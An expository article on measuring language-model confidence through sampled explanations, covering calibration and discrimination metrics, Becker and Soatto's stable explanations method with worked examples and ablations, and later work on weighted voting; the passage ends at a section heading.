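# Measuring a language model's confidence through the stability of its explanations

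## What it means to measure a model's confidence

Large language models write wrong answers as fluently as right ones. A confidence score is a number, usually from 0 to 1, meant to show how likely an answer is to be correct, so that a person or a program can accept some answers and check the others. Researchers have built such scores from many signals, including how a model's explanations vary when it answers the same question several times.

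Suppose someone asks a model five times which of four planets has the shortest day: (A) Mercury, (B) Earth, (C) Jupiter or (D) Mars. The first four responses choose C, for different reasons. The first is that Jupiter turns once in about ten hours. The second is Jupiter's flattened shape, a sign of fast rotation. The third is that giant planets spin faster than small rocky ones. The fourth is the false claim that Jupiter has no moons to slow it down. The fifth response chooses A because it mistakes Mercury's year, the 88 days it takes to circle the Sun, for its day.

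Each response is a sample, one text drawn at random from the model. Four of the five end in C, the correct answer, so the answer agreement (the share of samples that end in the same answer) is 0.8. But hardly any two explanations make the same argument, and one of the four that end in C relies on a false claim. The score for C could be 0.8, lower because the reasons differ, or higher because several different arguments lead to the same answer. The explanation about missing moons also may or may not deserve the same weight as the one about the ten-hour day. To settle these questions, we need to know something about where the variation comes from and have a test of what makes one score better than another.

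### Sampling and temperature

A language model produces text one token at a time, a token being a word or a piece of one. At each step the network computes a number, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits $z$ into probabilities. Lamb, Ivanova and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Semantic Uncertainty Quantification in Language Model Question-Answering via Token-Level Temperature Scaling*, use the standard form, in which a temperature $\tau$ divides every logit first:

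$$p_i = \frac{\exp(z_i/\tau)}{\sum_j \exp(z_j/\tau)}$$

If three candidate tokens have logits 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities at temperature 1 are about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The top token's probability rises to 0.87 at temperature 0.5 and falls to 0.51 at temperature 2. Temperature changes the gaps between the probabilities but keeps the tokens in the same order.

Sampling means drawing the next token at random according to these probabilities, appending it to the text and repeating the step. Greedy decoding always takes the most probable token, which removes the deliberate randomness. Small differences between samples grow because each drawn token becomes part of the context for all later ones. Ou, Liang and colleagues (2026), in *The Origins of Stochasticity*, a survey and benchmark of uncertainty methods, describe how this can lead samples in multi-step reasoning to different answers,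 or to the same answer through rationales that contradict each other. In the planet example, the samples end in two different answers, while the four explanations for C differ without contradicting one another.

How much the samples vary depends partly on the temperature the experimenter chooses. Becker and Soatto (2024), in *Cycles of Thought*, drew five explanations per question at temperature 0.7, while Wang and Zhang (2026), in *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models*, drew five responses at temperature 1.0. Temperature affects any score computed from the samples, so the same level of agreement need not mean the same thing in both experiments.

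A token probability is the chance that the model writes a given token next, so it doesn't directly measure confidence in an answer. Alves and Vermeersch (2026), in *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, point out that nothing computed during generation is the probability that the whole answer is correct.

### Explanations before and after the answer

The model computes each token's probability only from the text before it. If the explanation comes first, the answer's probability is $p(a \mid q, e)$, where $q$ is the question, $e$ the explanation and $a$ the answer. If the answer comes first, its probability is $p(a \mid q)$, and the explanation that follows cannot change it. The model writes that explanation with the answer already given, and it can write a fluent defence of a wrong answer.

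Most work on the subject uses explanations written before the answer, so that the explanation can influence the answer. The prompt usually asks for step-by-step reasoning, called chain of thought. Becker and Soatto go further and treat each explanation as turning the model into a slightly different classifier for the question. An explanation written first can still be misleading, and they cite earlier findings that chain-of-thought text can be biased.

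### What a method needs to see

White-box methods use a model's internal signals, such as token probabilities or hidden states (the lists of numbers the network computes before the logits). Black-box methods use only the text the model returns. The difference matters because many companies offer their models through interfaces that expose no hidden states and may not return token probabilities.

Counting answers and comparing explanations require only the model's text. Becker and Soatto's stable explanations method samples explanations and averages the answer probabilities they lead to, so it also needs the probability of each answer option from the model's output. Ou and colleagues list the method as black-box, and it doesn't use hidden states, but as published it doesn't work on a service that returns only text.

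### Entailment

Several methods involve judging how two pieces of text relate, and most of them use entailment. One text entails another if the second must be true whenever the first is. "Jupiter turns once every ten hours" entails "Jupiter turns at least twice in an Earth day". The second sentence doesn't entail the first, because a planet that turns at least twice a day could turn once every eight hours.

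Software can only estimate this relation. The usual tool is a natural language inference classifier, a smaller model trained on labelled pairs of texts. It takes one text as premise and another as hypothesis and returns three probabilities, for entailment, contradiction and neither. Because the relation has a direction, Wang and Zhang run the classifier both ways and average:

$$s_{\text{ent}}(y_i, y_j) = \tfrac{1}{2}\big(p(\text{ent} \mid y_i, y_j) + p(\text{ent} \mid y_j, y_i)\big)$$

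To count two responses as having the same meaning, researchers require that each entail the other. Lamb and colleagues group sampled answers this way, and semantic entropy, which measures how widely responses spread over different meanings, uses the same grouping.

Becker and Soatto use the language model itself instead of a separate classifier. They give it the question as premise and the explanation as hypothesis, ask whether the hypothesis is correct, and take the probability of "true" as the entailment score. This score is better understood as the model's estimate of how plausible the explanation is given the question, since a quiz question about planets doesn't strictly entail anything about how many moons Jupiter has. Entailment errors from either a classifier or the language model carry over into the confidence score, and Wang and Zhang caution that responses close in meaning can still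 differ in a crucial detail.

### Calibration and discrimination

A score is calibrated if its values match observed frequencies, so about 80% of the answers that receive 0.8 should be correct. Discrimination is the score's ability to rank correct answers above wrong ones.

A score can have either property alone. If a model gets 81% of its questions right and every answer receives a score of 0.81, calibration is perfect and the score is useless, because it never separates one answer from another. Now give every correct answer 0.30 and every wrong one 0.29. The ranking is flawless, and anyone who takes the numbers as probabilities will be badly misled. (Usage varies in the literature. *LLMs Show No Signs Of Individuated Metacognition* (2026) uses "calibration" for the ability to rank.)

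The standard measure of calibration is the expected calibration error, or ECE. Let $r_i$ be the confidence in answer $i$, let $c_i$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong, and sort the $N$ answers into $M$ bins $B_1, \dots, B_M$ by confidence. Then

$$\text{ECE} = \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m|}{N}\,\big|\text{acc}(B_m) - \text{conf}(B_m)\big|$$

where $\text{acc}(B_m)$ is the share of correct answers in a bin and $\text{conf}(B_m)$ the average confidence there. Lower is better, and ten bins are customary. (The appendix to *Cycles of Thought* prints the weight as $|B_m|/M$, evidently a slip for $|B_m|/N$.)

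ECE also depends on the model's accuracy, which complicates comparisons between models. *When Calibration Rankings Reverse* (2026) analyses two models that differ only in accuracy. Both have the same distribution of confidence on correct answers and the same distribution on wrong ones, so any gap in their calibration comes from accuracy alone.

The Brier score is the mean squared distance between confidence and outcome:

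$$\text{BS} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}(r_i - c_i)^2$$

The Brier score, for which lower is better, equals reliability minus resolution plus uncertainty. Reliability is a squared calibration error. Resolution measures how much accuracy differs between groups of answers with different confidence scores, so better discrimination lowers the Brier score. Uncertainty depends only on the model's overall accuracy.

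For discrimination by itself the usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores above a randomly chosen wrong one. With $n_+$ correct and $n_-$ wrong answers,

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{n_+ n_-}\sum_{i:\,c_i=1}\ \sum_{j:\,c_j=0}\Big(\mathbf{1}[r_i > r_j] + \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbf{1}[r_i = r_j]\Big)$$

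A value of 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

Suppose two correct answers have confidence scores of 0.9 and 0.6, and two wrong answers have scores of 0.7 and 0.2. There are four ways to pair a correct answer with a wrong one. The correct answer has the higher score in every pair except 0.6 and 0.7, so AUROC is 3/4 = 0.75. The Brier score is (0.01 + 0.16 + 0.49 + 0.04)/4 = 0.175, and most of it comes from the wrong answer scored 0.7.

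The term for ties matters because, with only five samples, the share that agree with an answer can take only a few values, so many questions get equal scores. Becker and Soatto break ties by adding a tiny random amount to each score, and they average the result over ten repetitions.

The area under the risk-coverage curve, AURC, imitates a system that answers only when it is confident enough. Sort the answers from most to least confident, and for each $K$ from 1 to $N$ compute the error rate among the top $K$. The average of these error rates is the AURC, and lower is better. Becker and Soatto plot accuracy instead of error, so in their tables higher is better:

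$$\text{AURC}_{\text{acc}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{K=1}^{N}\text{acc}(\text{top } K)$$

For the four answers above, accuracy is 1, 1/2, 2/3 and 1/2 as $K$ goes from 1 to 4. The accuracy version is therefore 2/3, and the usual version is 1/3.

Unlike AUROC, AURC depends on the model's accuracy. When AURC is computed from accuracy rather than error, a random confidence score gets an AURC equal to the share of correct answers. In Becker and Soatto's tests, GPT-4-turbo answered 92% of a set of physics questions correctly, so a random score would have an AURC of about 0.92. Verbalized confidence, the probability a model states when asked how sure it is, had an AURC of 0.956 on that set but an AUROC of only 0.644.

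### Reading the measures together

Alves and Vermeersch show unusually clearly that calibration and discrimination can diverge. They scored 10,705 answers from one small model with two billion parameters, nearly all of them to questions about a supplied passage, and the model got 81% right. The last column below shows the share of answers a system could accept while keeping at least 95% of the accepted answers correct.

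| Confidence score | ECE | AUROC | Accepted at 95% accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same value for every answer (the model's accuracy) | 0.00 | 0.50 | 0% |
| Score the model states with its answer | 0.07 | 0.57 | 0% |
| Average log-probability of the answer's tokens | 0.11 | 0.80 | 15.4% |
| Classifier trained on hidden states | 0.22 | 0.88 | 62.1% |

Further down the table, calibration gets worse but the scores become more useful. The hidden-state classifier's scores were generally too low, partly because its training gave correct answers less weight. The researchers corrected this easily by fitting a curve that maps each score to a new one without changing the order. ECE fell from 0.22 to 0.006, while AUROC stayed at 0.88. The Brier score fell from 0.16, no better than the constant score, to 0.09. Such a curve can't help a score that ranks answers badly, because it keeps the same order.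 Fitting the curve also requires answers already marked right or wrong, and a curve fitted on one kind of question may not suit another.

The evidence for the exact figures is limited to one small model and mostly one task, but *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) also found that the best-calibrated methods were not necessarily the best at identifying correct answers. When a score discriminates weakly, using it to reduce errors also means discarding many correct answers. *Hallucinations Undermine Trust; Metacognition is a Way Forward* (2026) simulates a well-calibrated score with an AUROC of 0.71, about the average in the literature it reviews. Cutting the error rate from 25% to 5% with that score means discarding 52% of the correct answers.

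The same measures give some evidence that the score works better when the model explains before it answers. Becker and Soatto computed their score on GPT-3.5-turbo, an OpenAI model from 2023, once with explanations the model wrote before its answer and once with explanations it wrote afterwards. Averaged over five sets of multiple-choice questions, AUROC was 0.80 with explanations first and 0.77 with explanations last, and ECE was 0.19 and 0.25 respectively. Each set had at most 250 questions, so some of the AUROC differences on individual sets could be due to chance. On TruthfulQA, a set built around common misconceptions, AUROC was 0.853 with explanations first and 0.839 with explanations last. But explanations first did better on every measure in all five sets, which is less likely to be chance.

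### Two senses of "stability"

Researchers call explanations stable in two senses. For Becker and Soatto, an explanation is stable if a model that is given it along with the question assigns nearly all the probability to one answer. In the extreme case, an answer has only one plausible explanation, and that explanation supports only that answer. A single explanation can be stable in this sense, even with no other sample to compare it to.

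In the other sense, stability means chain agreement, the degree to which sampled explanations share the same steps or structure. Measuring it requires at least two samples. Wang and Zhang describe a method called CoT Explanations, or COTA, which checks whether the steps of one sampled explanation have counterparts in another.

The planet example shows that stability and chain agreement can differ widely. The ten-hour day and the flattened shape each point firmly to Jupiter, so both explanations may be stable in Becker and Soatto's sense, but they share no steps, so their chain agreement is low. Conversely, a model might write nearly the same paragraph five times, each time weighing Jupiter against Mercury without settling on either. Chain agreement would be high, even though none of the explanations firmly supported an answer.

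Some researchers think explanations contain information about correctness that the final answers lack. They extract it either by weighting each explanation by how well it fits the question or by measuring how closely the explanations agree. Others think it is enough to count how many samples end in the same answer, or in answers with the same meaning. Still others think consistency of any kind shows only what a model tends to say, since a model can make the same mistake consistently.

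## The case for weighting explanations by how well they fit the question

In the planet example, a plain count gives a full vote to the sample that chose Jupiter because of a false claim about its moons. Becker and Soatto argue that this sample should have less influence than the one that cites the ten-hour day, because the false claim is a poor basis for answering the question. Their stable explanations method instead measures how strongly each explanation favours each option, and gives more weight to explanations that fit the question.

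### Each explanation as a classifier

A classifier takes an input and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list. A language model answering a multiple-choice question is a classifier, with the options as its labels. Its parameters stay the same, but an explanation placed before the answer changes the probabilities it returns, so each explanation in effect makes the model a different classifier. The model may give Jupiter nearly all the probability when its context includes the ten-hour day, but give Mercury the highest probability when its context includes the mix-up over Mercury's 88 days.

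Nobody knows in advance which of these classifiers to trust, so Becker and Soatto average over them, as Bayesian statisticians do when several models could account for the same data. The starting point is the law of total probability:

$$p(a \mid q) = \sum_{e} p(e \mid q)\; p(a \mid q, e)$$

The sum runs over every explanation $e$ the model could write for question $q$. Each term is the probability of answer $a$ given $e$, weighted by how likely the model is to write $e$. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* (2022) proposed sampling several chains of reasoning and taking the most common answer, and *Training Chain-of-Thought via Latent-Variable Inference* (2023) describes that vote as a way to approximate the sum.

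Becker and Soatto object to using $p(e \mid q)$ as the only weight. It measures how likely the model is to produce a particular run of words, which depends on phrasing as well as on sense. They want the weight to reflect how plausible the explanation is, so they add the entailment score $\rho(e)$, the model's own estimate of that plausibility. Likely explanations still turn up more often, because the method samples them from the model. In effect, then, the method estimates

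$$\frac{\sum_e p(e \mid q)\,\rho(e)\,p(a \mid q, e)}{\sum_e p(e \mid q)\,\rho(e)}$$

In Bayesian terms, $p(e \mid q)$ acts as the prior, the weight an explanation has before anyone checks it, and $\rho(e)$ acts as the likelihood, the evidence from the check.

Why should plausibility matter, if an explanation already leads firmly to an answer? Becker and Soatto reply with an idea from transductive learning, in which a classifier adapts to the particular test question as well as to past data. The explanation "the right answer is always the first option" would settle the planet question at once, in favour of Mercury. It would also ruin the model's answers to most other questions. Ideally one would check each explanation against all those other questions, but that costs far too much. Becker and Soatto look instead for an explanation $e$ and answer $y$ that minimise

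$$\ell(\phi(x, e),\, y) + \lambda\, g(e)$$

Here $\phi(x,e)$ is the model's answer distribution for question $x$ given explanation $e$. The loss $\ell$ is small when that distribution puts high probability on $y$, $g(e)$ penalises explanations that don't fit the question, and $\lambda$ sets the penalty's weight. They hypothesise that a plausible explanation wouldn't have made many earlier answers worse, which would let the penalty approximate the full check with less computation. The method then averages over explanations instead of picking the best one.

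They draw a second parallel with Solomonoff induction, a theoretical scheme that predicts new data by averaging over all computer programs, giving shorter programs more weight. No computer can carry it out. Their version replaces programs with explanations that a language model can read, and program length with the model's probability for the text, so that sampling can approximate the average.

### The algorithm

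For a multiple-choice question and a chosen number of explanations $N$, the method runs as follows.

1. Ask the model for an explanation followed by an answer, and repeat this $N$ times.
2. Discard the answers and keep the explanations $e_1, \dots, e_N$.
3. Give the model the question as premise and $e_n$ as hypothesis, ask whether the hypothesis is correct, and record the probability of "true" as $\rho_n$.
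4. Give the model $e_n$ as an argument about the question, and read the probability of each option, $p(a \mid q, e_n)$.
5. Average those probabilities, using the entailment scores as weights:

$$\hat p(a \mid q) = \sum_{n=1}^{N} \frac{\rho_n}{\sum_{m=1}^{N}\rho_m}\; p(a \mid q, e_n)$$

Discarding the answers in step 2 loses little, because each is one random draw, while step 4 uses the whole distribution. The step 4 prompt also asks the model to act as an analyst who considers arguments from different perspectives, so the model can reject an argument it just wrote.

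With five explanations, the method takes fifteen calls to the model, compared with five for answer agreement. The ten extra calls are short because each only has to return the probabilities for the next token. On a service that returns only text, a user would have to repeat each of these ten calls many times and count the replies to estimate the probabilities.

### A worked example

Suppose the model writes three explanations for a question. The first two lead it to favour option A, and the third leads it to favour another option.

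| Explanation | Entailment score | Share of total weight | Probability of A | Sampled answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.9 | 0.50 | 0.70 | A |
| Second | 0.8 | 0.44 | 0.60 | A |
| Third | 0.1 | 0.06 | 0.05 | Another option |

The confidence in A is

$$\frac{0.9 \times 0.70 + 0.8 \times 0.60 + 0.1 \times 0.05}{0.9 + 0.8 + 0.1} = \frac{1.115}{1.8} \approx 0.62$$

A would score 0.67 in a vote, with two samples out of three. Averaging the probabilities without weights gives (0.70 + 0.60 + 0.05)/3 = 0.45. The score falls because the two supporting explanations leave 30% and 40% of the probability for the other options, which a vote doesn't count. Adding the entailment weights raises the score to 0.62, because the third explanation now has about a twentieth of the total weight instead of a third.

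Another option is to keep the votes and weight them by entailment. A then gets (0.9 + 0.8)/1.8 = 0.94, far above any of the other scores. The score is this high because the only explanation that favors another answer gets almost no weight, and the other two count as full votes for A even though the model was less than certain of A under each.

Because the method divides by the total weight, it compares the explanations for a question only with one another. If the three entailment scores were 0.09, 0.08 and 0.01, the result would still be 0.62. Having only poor explanations for a question therefore doesn't lower the result.

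The result also depends heavily on the entailment scores being right. If the model had scored the first explanation 0.1 and the third 0.9, confidence in A would drop from 0.62 to 0.33. The same model writes the explanations, scores them and reads off the answers, so one false belief can affect all three steps.

### Answers that survive the cycle

The title *Cycles of Thought* comes from another interpretation of the method, as a search for fixed points. Imagine a loop of two steps. The model writes an explanation for a given answer, and then it answers the question again with that explanation in its context. Becker and Soatto compare this to an expert who considers different conclusions and asks where each line of thought leads. The chance that the loop moves from answer $a$ to answer $a'$ in one round is

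$$T(a \to a') = \sum_e p(e \mid q, a)\; p(a' \mid q, e)$$

An answer is a fixed point if the loop nearly always leads from it back to itself, so $T(a \to a)$ is close to 1. Suppose Jupiter leads back to Jupiter 95% of the time and to Mercury otherwise, while Mercury leads back to itself only 30% of the time and to Jupiter otherwise. After many rounds, the loop will be at Jupiter about 93% of the time, wherever it started. If Mercury also led back to itself 95% of the time, the loop would stay at its first answer for about twenty rounds on average, and the results of a short run would mostly reflect where it started.

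The algorithm samples explanations before the model has given any answer, then carries out only the second step of this loop. An answer is a fixed point of the loop when its plausible explanations lead the model to assign nearly all the probability back to that answer. Such explanations also raise the confidence score the algorithm gives the answer. A wrong answer can also be a fixed point if the model has a firm but false explanation for it.

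### Telling good explanations from bad ones

The weights are only useful if bad explanations tend to get lower entailment scores. Becker and Soatto checked this on TruthfulQA. They gave GPT-3.5-turbo questions, each with a correct or incorrect answer, and asked it to explain why that answer could be correct. They then compared the explanations for correct answers with those for incorrect ones.

Explanations of correct answers had a slightly higher average log-likelihood than explanations of wrong answers, but the two distributions overlapped so much that likelihood barely helped to tell them apart. With entailment scores, the explanations of wrong answers had a distinct tail that the weighting could discount. Entailment therefore identified some of the bad explanations, but Becker and Soatto acknowledge that it missed others.

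The result also depended on the wording of the check. On MMLU, a set of exam questions in many subjects, asking whether each explanation was the most likely one, or whether it completely described the question, did not separate explanations of right answers from explanations of wrong ones. In these tests, the model was also given an answer and wrote an explanation for it, whereas the method uses explanations written before an answer. An explanation written for an assigned wrong answer may be easier to spot than a mistake the model makes on its own.

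Other work supports the finding that likelihood is a weak guide. *Self-Consistency Improves Chain of Thought Reasoning in Language Models* compared a plain vote with one that weighted each reasoning path by its normalised probability, and found very similar accuracy. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) measured Qwen 2.5's uncertainty at each step of its solutions to school mathematics problems. On average, uncertainty fell in much the same way in correct and incorrect solutions, but it differed between them in certain stretches, and its profile along the whole text predicted correctness well. Token probabilities thus contain some information that Becker and Soatto's comparison couldn't detect, because a single likelihood for the whole explanation doesn't show where the model was unsure.

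### How well the scores rank answers

Becker and Soatto tested the method on five sets of multiple-choice questions: TruthfulQA, CommonsenseQA (everyday knowledge), MedQA (medical exams), and the law and physics questions from MMLU. They used up to 250 questions per set for GPT-3.5-turbo and, because of the cost, 100 for GPT-4-turbo (both November 2023 versions). The models generated five explanations per question at temperature 0.7. Becker and Soatto applied all the scores to the same answers, which the models had given at temperature 0.

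The table shows AUROC for answer agreement and for the stable explanations method with its standard prompt.

| Question set | Average length in characters | GPT-3.5, answer agreement | GPT-3.5, stable explanations | GPT-4, answer agreement | GPT-4, stable explanations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CommonsenseQA | 151 | 0.763 | 0.779 | 0.734 | 0.875 |
| MMLU physics | 172 | 0.847 | 0.834 | 0.877 | 0.870 |
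| TruthfulQA | 329 | 0.805 | 0.853 | 0.794 | 0.948 |
| MedQA | 916 | 0.781 | 0.798 | 0.830 | 0.818 |
| MMLU law | 1,233 | 0.751 | 0.736 | 0.768 | 0.782 |
| Average | | 0.789 | 0.800 | 0.801 | 0.859 |

On GPT-3.5 the average advantage is about 0.01, which is too small to mean much. On GPT-4 it is about 0.06, and it comes entirely from CommonsenseQA and TruthfulQA. On the other three sets the two scores are within 0.014 of each other, and answer agreement is ahead on two of them. (The method's calibration was no better than that of answer agreement on either model, though Becker and Soatto consider ECE a misleading measure.)

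Becker and Soatto conclude that the method helps most with complex questions. On GPT-3.5, it fell slightly short of the best alternative on the two sets with the shortest questions, CommonsenseQA and physics. The best alternative was the plain probability of the answer token for CommonsenseQA, with an AUROC of 0.793, and answer agreement for physics. They suggest that short questions resemble ordinary classification tasks, where extra reasoning helps less. The GPT-4 results fit this explanation poorly, since CommonsenseQA has the shortest questions of all and shows one of the two large gains.

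Small samples may account for some of this unevenness. GPT-4 answered 92 of the 100 physics questions correctly, so AUROC on that set depends on how the scores rank eight wrong answers. Moving one of them from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change AUROC by 1/8, or 0.125. CommonsenseQA has about sixteen errors and TruthfulQA about fifteen. The differences of 0.14 and 0.15 on those sets are harder to attribute to chance, but they are still based on few errors, and the tables give no confidence intervals.

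Becker and Soatto also ran the method with a chain-of-thought prompt. Average AUROC hardly changed, at 0.802 on GPT-3.5 and 0.852 on GPT-4, but the results on individual sets changed a great deal. On GPT-4, AUROC rose from 0.818 to 0.908 on MedQA and fell from 0.782 to 0.713 on law. Becker and Soatto report an improvement on every set for GPT-4, but AUROC improves on every set only if one picks the better of the two prompts for each. The changes between prompts are larger than the method's average advantage over answer agreement, whether they come from the prompt or from chance.

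On MedQA, Becker and Soatto ranked GPT-4's answers by confidence and found no errors in the top half. That is a good result for anyone who wants to accept some answers and check the rest. But the top half is only 50 answers, so its true error rate could still be as high as about 6%.

Some of the method's success at detecting wrong answers comes from finding better ones. On the physics questions, GPT-3.5's default answers were right 57% of the time, while the option with the highest stable explanations score was right 72% of the time. When the explanations favour a different option, the default answer gets a low score, and a sensible user would switch to that option instead of just distrusting the default. Answer agreement benefits from sampled reasoning in the same way, so this doesn't bias the comparison between the two methods, but it gives both an advantage over scores that involve no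 reasoning, such as plain token probability.

### Which of the two changes helps

Becker and Soatto ran an ablation, an experiment that removes parts of a method to see what each contributes. They tested a weighted vote, which counts the sampled answers but weights them by entailment, and an unweighted average, which uses the answer probabilities but weights all explanations equally. Together with answer agreement and the full method, these cover every combination of the two changes. The averages below are for GPT-3.5 and exclude the law questions.

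| Score | Reads answer probabilities | Weights by entailment | Average AUROC on four sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer agreement | No | No | 0.799 |
| Weighted vote | No | Yes | 0.775 |
| Unweighted average | Yes | No | 0.813 |
| Full method | Yes | Yes | 0.816 |

Nearly all of the gain comes from reading the answer probabilities. Adding entailment weights to the unweighted average raises AUROC by only 0.003, and adding them to a vote makes the vote worse. The comparison with answer agreement is slightly inexact because the explanations for that method came from the chain-of-thought prompt. Still, Becker and Soatto's argument depends on weighting explanations by how well they fit the question, and the weights contribute very little here.

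The law questions need separate treatment because the published table is inconsistent. It lists the full method's AUROC on law as 0.792, which is the result with the chain-of-thought prompt. In the other four rows, the full method's results match those with the standard prompt, which gave 0.736 on law. The unweighted average scored 0.774 on law, but the table doesn't show which prompt was used. If it was the chain-of-thought prompt, the full method did better by about 0.02. If it was the standard prompt, the full method did worse by about 0.04.

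The best evidence for the weights is from MedQA, where they raised AUROC from 0.778 to 0.798. However, the full method picked the right option slightly less often than the unweighted average on four of the five datasets.

Reading probabilities could also beat counting votes with only five samples because it removes the noise of drawing an answer and avoids most ties. Each sampled answer is a random draw from the distribution that its explanation leads to. With the same prompt and temperature and enough samples, the share of votes for an option would approach the average of its probabilities, so some of the advantage might disappear with a larger vote.

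### When the explanation already contains the answer

Probabilities read after an explanation are informative only if the explanation leaves room for doubt. An explanation written after the answer leaves little, which may be why Becker and Soatto's method did worse with such explanations. AUROC fell most on MedQA, from 0.798 to 0.743. The average over the five datasets also fell below that of answer agreement, so the method's whole advantage on GPT-3.5 depends on explaining before answering. *Calibrating Large Language Models with Sample Consistency* offers some independent support. It derived confidence scores from agreement between samples and found that large models were much better calibrated when they explained before answering.

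*Measuring and Mitigating Post-hoc Rationalization in Reverse Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) gives a way to measure how far reasoning written for a fixed answer merely encodes that answer. Let $\ell(A \mid Q)$ be the average log-probability per token of the response $A$ given the question $Q$, and let $\ell(A \mid Q, R)$ be the same quantity once the model has also read the reasoning $R$. The score is the share of the original surprise that the reasoning removes:

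$$\mathcal{A}_{\text{prob}} = \frac{\ell(A \mid Q, R) - \ell(A \mid Q)}{-\,\ell(A \mid Q)}$$

with values below 0 set to 0. If the average log-probability rises from −2 bits to −0.2 bits, the score is 1.8/2 = 0.9. Sound reasoning should also make its conclusion easier to predict, so a high score doesn't prove that the reasoning is empty. It is a warning sign, because a text that mostly encodes an answer will lead the model back to it whether or not it is right.

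Explanations written before the answer can have the same problem. *The Cost of Reasoning* (Welch, Konuk and Smith, 2026) examines models that answer questions about images, with and without step-by-step reasoning. In one example, the correct measurement was 2 inches, but the model's confidence in 3 inches rose sharply as its reasoning converged on that number, before it had formally given an answer. The paper calls this implicit answer conditioning. By the time the model writes its answer, the reasoning has usually determined it, so the answer's probability mainly reflects its consistency with that reasoning.

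Across four question sets, reasoning tended to make scores based on answer probabilities worse at ranking answers, even where it made the answers more accurate. The effect was stronger in a model trained to reason than in one prompted to reason. Confidence was lower on average when the reasoning was longer, so length alone doesn't explain the inflated probabilities. Agreement among ten sampled answers remained reliable and often improved.

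Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, found an even starker effect in text. He used Qwen3, a family of models that can answer with or without a reasoning phase using the same parameters. In the eight-billion-parameter version, a higher log-probability for the answer predicted correctness when reasoning was off but error when it was on.

These results don't directly apply to the stable explanations method. The scores that Welch and colleagues found unreliable use the probability that each response gives to its own answer. If one response gives A a probability of 1 and another gives B a probability of 1, both look confident. Becker and Soatto score each option across all the explanations. In that case, A gets 1 from one explanation and 0 from the other, so its unweighted average of 0.5 reflects the disagreement.

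But if every explanation settles the answer, the probabilities add nothing to the vote. In the worked example, the values 0.70, 0.60 and 0.05 would become 1, 1 and 0. The unweighted average would then equal the vote, at 0.67, and the full method would equal the weighted vote, at 0.94. In the ablation, the weighted vote did worse than plain answer agreement on four of the five sets. This suggests that the method would lose its advantage on models that reason at length and reach a firm conclusion. Becker and Soatto's experiments don't test this, because they used models from 2023 that wrote their explanations on request.

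### Weights in later work

Later researchers have mostly reused parts of the method, and no one seems to have published a replication of the whole method on newer models. Wang and Zhang list seven explanation-based methods in their review but not this one, which is to be expected because the review covers only methods that work without output probabilities.

Weighted voting has had the most attention, with conflicting results. *General Purpose Verification for Chain of Thought Prompting* (2024) used verifiers to score chains of reasoning and weighted each chain's vote by its score. On identical sets of chains, the weighted vote beat the plain majority in over 96% of cases, although the paper describes the improvement as slight. *Confidence Improves Self-Consistency in LLMs* (2025) weights each reasoning path's vote by the model's own confidence in that path. In its motivating calculation,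 a vote reaches 90% accuracy with fewer than ten samples if correct answers get twice the weight of incorrect ones. This assumes that the weights distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones.

Althoubi found that weighting votes by confidence usually doesn't improve on plain majority voting enough to matter. He tried seven weighting methods on eight models and five sets of questions, with eight samples per question. After correcting for multiple comparisons, he found that none of the 280 weighted votes was significantly better than the plain vote. Without the correction, five were, fewer than the fourteen expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes chose the same answer 98.5% of the time. When they differed, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time.

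Althoubi tested which answer a vote selects, using signals that included the model's verification of its own answer but not Becker and Soatto's entailment score. A confidence score can rank the questions better without changing any selected answer, by giving lower scores to questions where the winning answer rests on weak explanations. His results therefore don't contradict Becker and Soatto's claim about ranking, and they agree with the ablation, in which the entailment weights failed to improve the choice of answers. Althoubi argues that researchers should judge confidence signals by the decisions they improve, not by how well they discriminate.

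Reading answer probabilities after the reasoning has spread more widely than entailment weighting. *PiCSAR* (2025) scores each chain of reasoning by adding two terms:

$$\log p(r \mid x) + \log p(y \mid r, x)$$

The first term is the log-likelihood of the reasoning $r$ given the question $x$, and the second is the log-probability of the answer $y$ given the reasoning. The method then picks the best chain instead of averaging over all chains. According to the paper, the answer term often determines which chain is picked when several are about equally plausible, which fits Becker and Soatto's finding that likelihood separates explanations poorly.

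*Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) stays closer to the unweighted average. It averages the support for each answer over sampled reasoning, raises the result to a power $\alpha$ and rescales so that the probabilities add up to 1:

$$p_\alpha(a \mid q) \propto \Big(\frac{1}{K}\sum_{k=1}^{K} p(a \mid q, e_k)\Big)^{\alpha}$$

With averages of 0.45, 0.35 and 0.20 and a power of 4, the leading answer rises from 0.45 to about 0.71. With a large enough power, the method always chooses the answer with the most support. A high power is useful for picking an answer, but the increase comes from the chosen power, not from new evidence about the question. *Latent Chain-of-Thought for Visual Reasoning* (2025) applies a similar idea to questions about images, comparing answers by their likelihood over several sampled rationales and adjusting for text length.

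*CoRA* (2026) checks explanations during training. After the model writes a rationale, the method takes the probability the model assigns to its chosen option as its confidence. A separate score measures how well the rationale supports that answer, and the training reward encourages the confidence to match the score. Weak support therefore counts against high confidence even when there is only one rationale, whereas in Becker and Soatto's method, support for an explanation only changes its weight relative to the other samples.

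## The case for comparing sampled explanations with one another

Becker and Soatto's method evaluates each explanation separately. Other researchers measure confidence by comparing the explanations with one another. They argue that a model's explanations will be much the same in every sample if it has learned why the answer holds, but will tend to differ if it is making them up. If they are right, five samples that choose Jupiter because it turns once in ten hours deserve more trust than five that choose it for reasons unrelated to one another, even though answer agreement is 1 in both cases.

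The main objection is that sound explanations can differ, as the ten-hour day and the flattened shape do in the planet example. Two valid proofs of a theorem can differ in every line. A model that can reach an answer in several sound ways may understand the question better than a model with only one, yet its chain agreement will be lower. Software can also mistake a paraphrase of a step for a different step.

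### Matching steps

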